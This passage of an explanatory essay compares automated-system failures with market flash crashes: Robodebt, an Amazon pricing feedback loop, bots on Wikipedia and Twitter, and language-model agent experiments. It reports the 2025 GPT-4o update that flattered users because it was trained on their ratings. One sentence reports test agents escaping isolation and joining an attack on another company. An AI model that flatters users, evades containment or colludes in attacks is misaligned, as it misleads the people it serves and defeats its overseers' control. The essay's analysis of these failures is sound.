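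The government avoided this work by making each person disprove the debt, sometimes with pay records from five years earlier. The inquiry also thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the real overpayments. The remaining mismatches were therefore less likely to be real debts than the ones officers had chosen to examine.

The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about $2,000 each. Some of these people had been overpaid, but by less than the government took back.

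### Why a slow failure lasted four years

Unlike Knight Capital's router, Robodebt worked slowly. It reached an average of about 8,300 people a month, so there was plenty of time to stop it. A pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned cases would lead to debts that were probably wrong. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry.

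The department paused the program in January 2017. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the program was operating within the law, and the department resumed it. The Ombudsman had not received all the relevant information. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might conflict with social security law, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The commission also found that a second official had misled staff at another department who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

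The inquiry into Robodebt found dishonesty and collusion, and people kept the program running after they had good reason to stop it. This makes it a weaker parallel to an accidental market crash. Before the inquiry, the judge who approved the first compensation settlement in 2021 had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the program was unlawful, and he preferred to think of it as a blunder.

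Robodebt most clearly met one of the four conditions in the argument from markets, because it made more decisions than people could review. It also treated everyone alike, so one bad assumption affected people with irregular pay all over the country. The people who might have corrected the errors were missing too, because the government had designed the scheme to need fewer of them, whereas market makers withdraw under stress.

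Programs acting on each other's outputs mattered much less. One person's debt could lead to automatic deductions from their benefits or the seizure of their tax refund, but it didn't create a debt for anyone else. The harm grew for as long as the program ran, as it did with Knight's router.

Refunds reversed only part of the harm. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed it money. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, a court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people.

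The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review. It also recommended that the government publish the rules its programs follow and consider giving a public body the power to audit those programs. The commission warned that the speed and scale of AI could make a future failure even worse, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An audit could have found the averaging error quickly by comparing the formula's results with a few real payslips. A language model's reasons for rejecting a claim may be much harder to check.

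### Two sellers and a book about flies

In Robodebt, one program made the same error repeatedly. In 2011, two programs on Amazon drove up the price of a biology textbook, each raising its price in response to the other's.

A researcher in Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print (Eisen, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other for $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011).

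Eisen watched the prices every day and worked out the rules, which Adweek quotes. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's price. A few hours later, the second set its own at 1.270589 times the first's new price. Together, these two steps gave

second seller's new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × its old price ≈ 1.268 × its old price

The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Ten rounds of such increases would raise the price from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, the book's peak on 18 April. At the same rate, a copy priced at $135 would reach that peak in about seven weeks.

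Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, so it needed a higher price to cover the cost, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

The prices rose because the two rules multiplied together gave 1.268, which acts as a feedback gain above 1. If the second seller had added only 0.1%, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program alone. A maximum price of $500 in either program would have stopped the climb, even if that seller knew nothing about the other's rule.

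The first seller eventually noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* notes that the second seller's price then dropped automatically to $134.97.

This is a clear case of programs acting on each other's outputs, but the other three conditions don't explain it. The two programs followed different rules, so using more varied programs wouldn't necessarily have helped. The harm was tiny, because the prices were only offers and anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

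Pricing programs may do more harm when their prices look normal. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on people and programs that share a market or an online community. It cites experiments in which programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, much like the simulated traders that learned to act as a cartel. Studies of petrol stations and online shops suggest the same. Customers can't easily notice, because a price 5% too high doesn't look like a mistake.

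### Bots on Wikipedia and social media

Wikipedia's bots are mostly simple programs that fix links, sort articles into categories and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight*, a 2017 paper that shares two authors with the review, examined ten years of edits. On the English Wikipedia over that period, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, while each person undid other people's edits about three times. News reports described the bots as fighting for years.

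Those averages exaggerate the conflict, partly because a bot makes far more edits than a person. An edit that reverses another may also be useful. For example, if an article moves to a new title and later moves back, one bot may update the links after the first move and another may change them back after the second. The second bot has then undone the first bot's work, although both edits were correct.

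Tsvetkova and colleagues accept this milder reading in their 2024 review, writing that these encounters are mostly routine maintenance and rarely real conflicts between bots, though some reflect disputes between the bots' owners. Wikipedia's programs acted on each other's outputs and made far more edits than people could check one by one, but this didn't cause a runaway failure.

One reason is that the site doesn't depend on a single program. When ClueBot NG, its main anti-vandalism bot, stopped working for a time, other programs and human editors still removed the vandalism, though more slowly. Wikipedia also requires bots to identify themselves and get approval, so people can find the owner of a faulty one.

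Twitter's bots usually hid what they were. They made up an estimated 9–15% of users, according to the review. But one study found that 2% of interactions were between two bots, 19% went from bots to people, and 76% were between people, so a rumour had to spread mostly through human decisions. On sites with low credibility, bots linked to true and false stories about equally, but people preferred the false ones.

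The bots could still affect which stories people saw, because they posted a lot and sent doubtful stories to people with many followers soon after the stories appeared. In simulations, they could also make people who disagreed with them less willing to speak. If this happens on real networks, it resembles market makers withdrawing, because the people who might have corrected a false story have gone quiet.

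Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that social bots have significantly influenced elections and public opinion. Measurements of bot activity can't establish this, because a message may reach a voter without changing their vote. The review also relies on selected examples rather than a systematic search, so it can't show how often bots do harm.

Reddit is a discussion site where volunteers moderate separate communities. Many use Automod, a bot that enforces each community's rules, but it doesn't always save them work, because they have to keep updating it as users change their language and answer many complaints from people it has wrongly banned. People who replied to obvious joke bots on the site picked up the bots' words and mood, so knowing that an account is automated doesn't fully prevent people from copying it.

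### When bots help

Bots sometimes improve a group by behaving unlike people. In experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues describe, everyone in a network had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. A group can get stuck with one clash that nobody wants to fix, and a bot that sometimes changes colour at random can break the deadlock. Well-placed bots with a little randomness helped groups find a solution faster, even when people knew the bots were there. In another game, bots trained to imitate people adapted too slowly and made groups of people and bots do worse.

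Results are less consistent when people have to give something up for the group. In some experiments, hidden bots that always cooperated encouraged people to do the same, but in others, cooperation did not improve. People generally cooperate less once they know they are dealing with a bot. Hiding the bots may therefore make them more effective, but it also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what they do.

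Even useful programs can drive people away. On Zooniverse, where volunteers help scientists sort data, volunteers and a program found possible exploding stars better when their judgements were combined than either did alone, but fewer volunteers stayed. In online auctions, newcomers who lost to programs that bid at the last moment were less likely to come back. Although these people leave over months and market makers can leave in seconds, the result could be similar if nobody is left to notice the program's mistakes.

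The review recommends using varied programs, making them identify themselves and testing how they behave together. The evidence from Wikipedia supports all three recommendations. The case of the Amazon sellers shows that variety isn't enough without the tests.

### One model in millions of conversations

Most of these bots were simple and had many different owners, whereas a single company controls a popular chatbot and can change how it answers everyone at once.

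On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and users posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had thought the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release specifically measured flattery. The company released the update anyway and recognised the problem over the following weekend from users' reactions and its own monitoring.

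OpenAI thought several changes, each of which had looked useful separately, had combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. It also weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

A trial of what users prefer can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose flattery slightly pleases 99 users in 100 and encourages the other one to make a harmful decision. The flattering version will probably get more approval, even if the harmful decision matters more than the 99 pleasant conversations.

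The update met the condition of similar responses to a very high degree, and nobody could have reviewed all the conversations. But one flattering answer didn't make the model flatter the next user. The only feedback loop ran through users' ratings and later training, which is much slower than the loop between falling prices and stop orders. The people who could correct the model were also still involved, since the testers had raised a concern before the release.

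### Groups of language-model agents

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether language-model agents would form shared habits without a leader. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if the names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, but whole groups settled on one name. Some groups consistently favoured a particular name even though the agents had shown no preference for it when tested alone.

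A committed minority that always used a different name could also make the whole group switch. This is a kind of conformity, but the agents were rewarded for agreeing, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents that have a reason to disagree.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested polarisation the same year with a simulated social network. Its agents had political views and could post, share and follow, but no program chose posts to keep them interested. The agents still divided into political camps, a few accounts got most of the attention, and extreme voices spread further. But the agents had learned from text written by people, so they may have been copying what people say about online politics.

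Evidence from agents in public use is harder to interpret. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed to have 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned those accounts and that the site had no way to check whether an account was an AI agent. A strange conversation there could therefore have come from agents interacting with each other, from one owner's instructions, or from a person pretending to be an agent.

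In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test communicated with each other and joined in an attack on another company's systems.

### Comparing these cases with a flash crash

No well-documented failure of automated systems that deal with people has matched a flash crash in speed, breadth and reversal all at once.

| Case | Duration | Breadth | Reversal |
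|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of May 2010 | 36 minutes | The US share market | Almost complete |
| Robodebt | More than four years | About 433,000 people | Refunds, but lasting harm |
| Amazon book | Probably weeks | One book | Complete |
| GPT-4o update | About four days | A large share of ChatGPT's users | Old model restored, effects on users unknown |

The GPT-4o update comes closest to a large trading failure. It suddenly reached a huge number of people, and OpenAI was able to reverse it within days because it alone controlled the model. But the update set off no chain reaction, and nobody has a measure of its severity comparable to a fall in price.

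Ordinary software outside markets has failed faster than this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by then, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The failure was as sudden and broad as a flash crash, but recovery was much slower because staff had to repair many computers by hand.

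Outsiders also did much to expose the failures in the table that involved people. Welfare recipients took the Australian government to court, a biologist checked the price of a book every day, and ChatGPT's users shared its strangest answers. Each fault was large enough to recognise from a few examples. If the GPT-4o update had made the model only slightly more flattering, users might not have noticed, and OpenAI's release tests wouldn't have measured the change.
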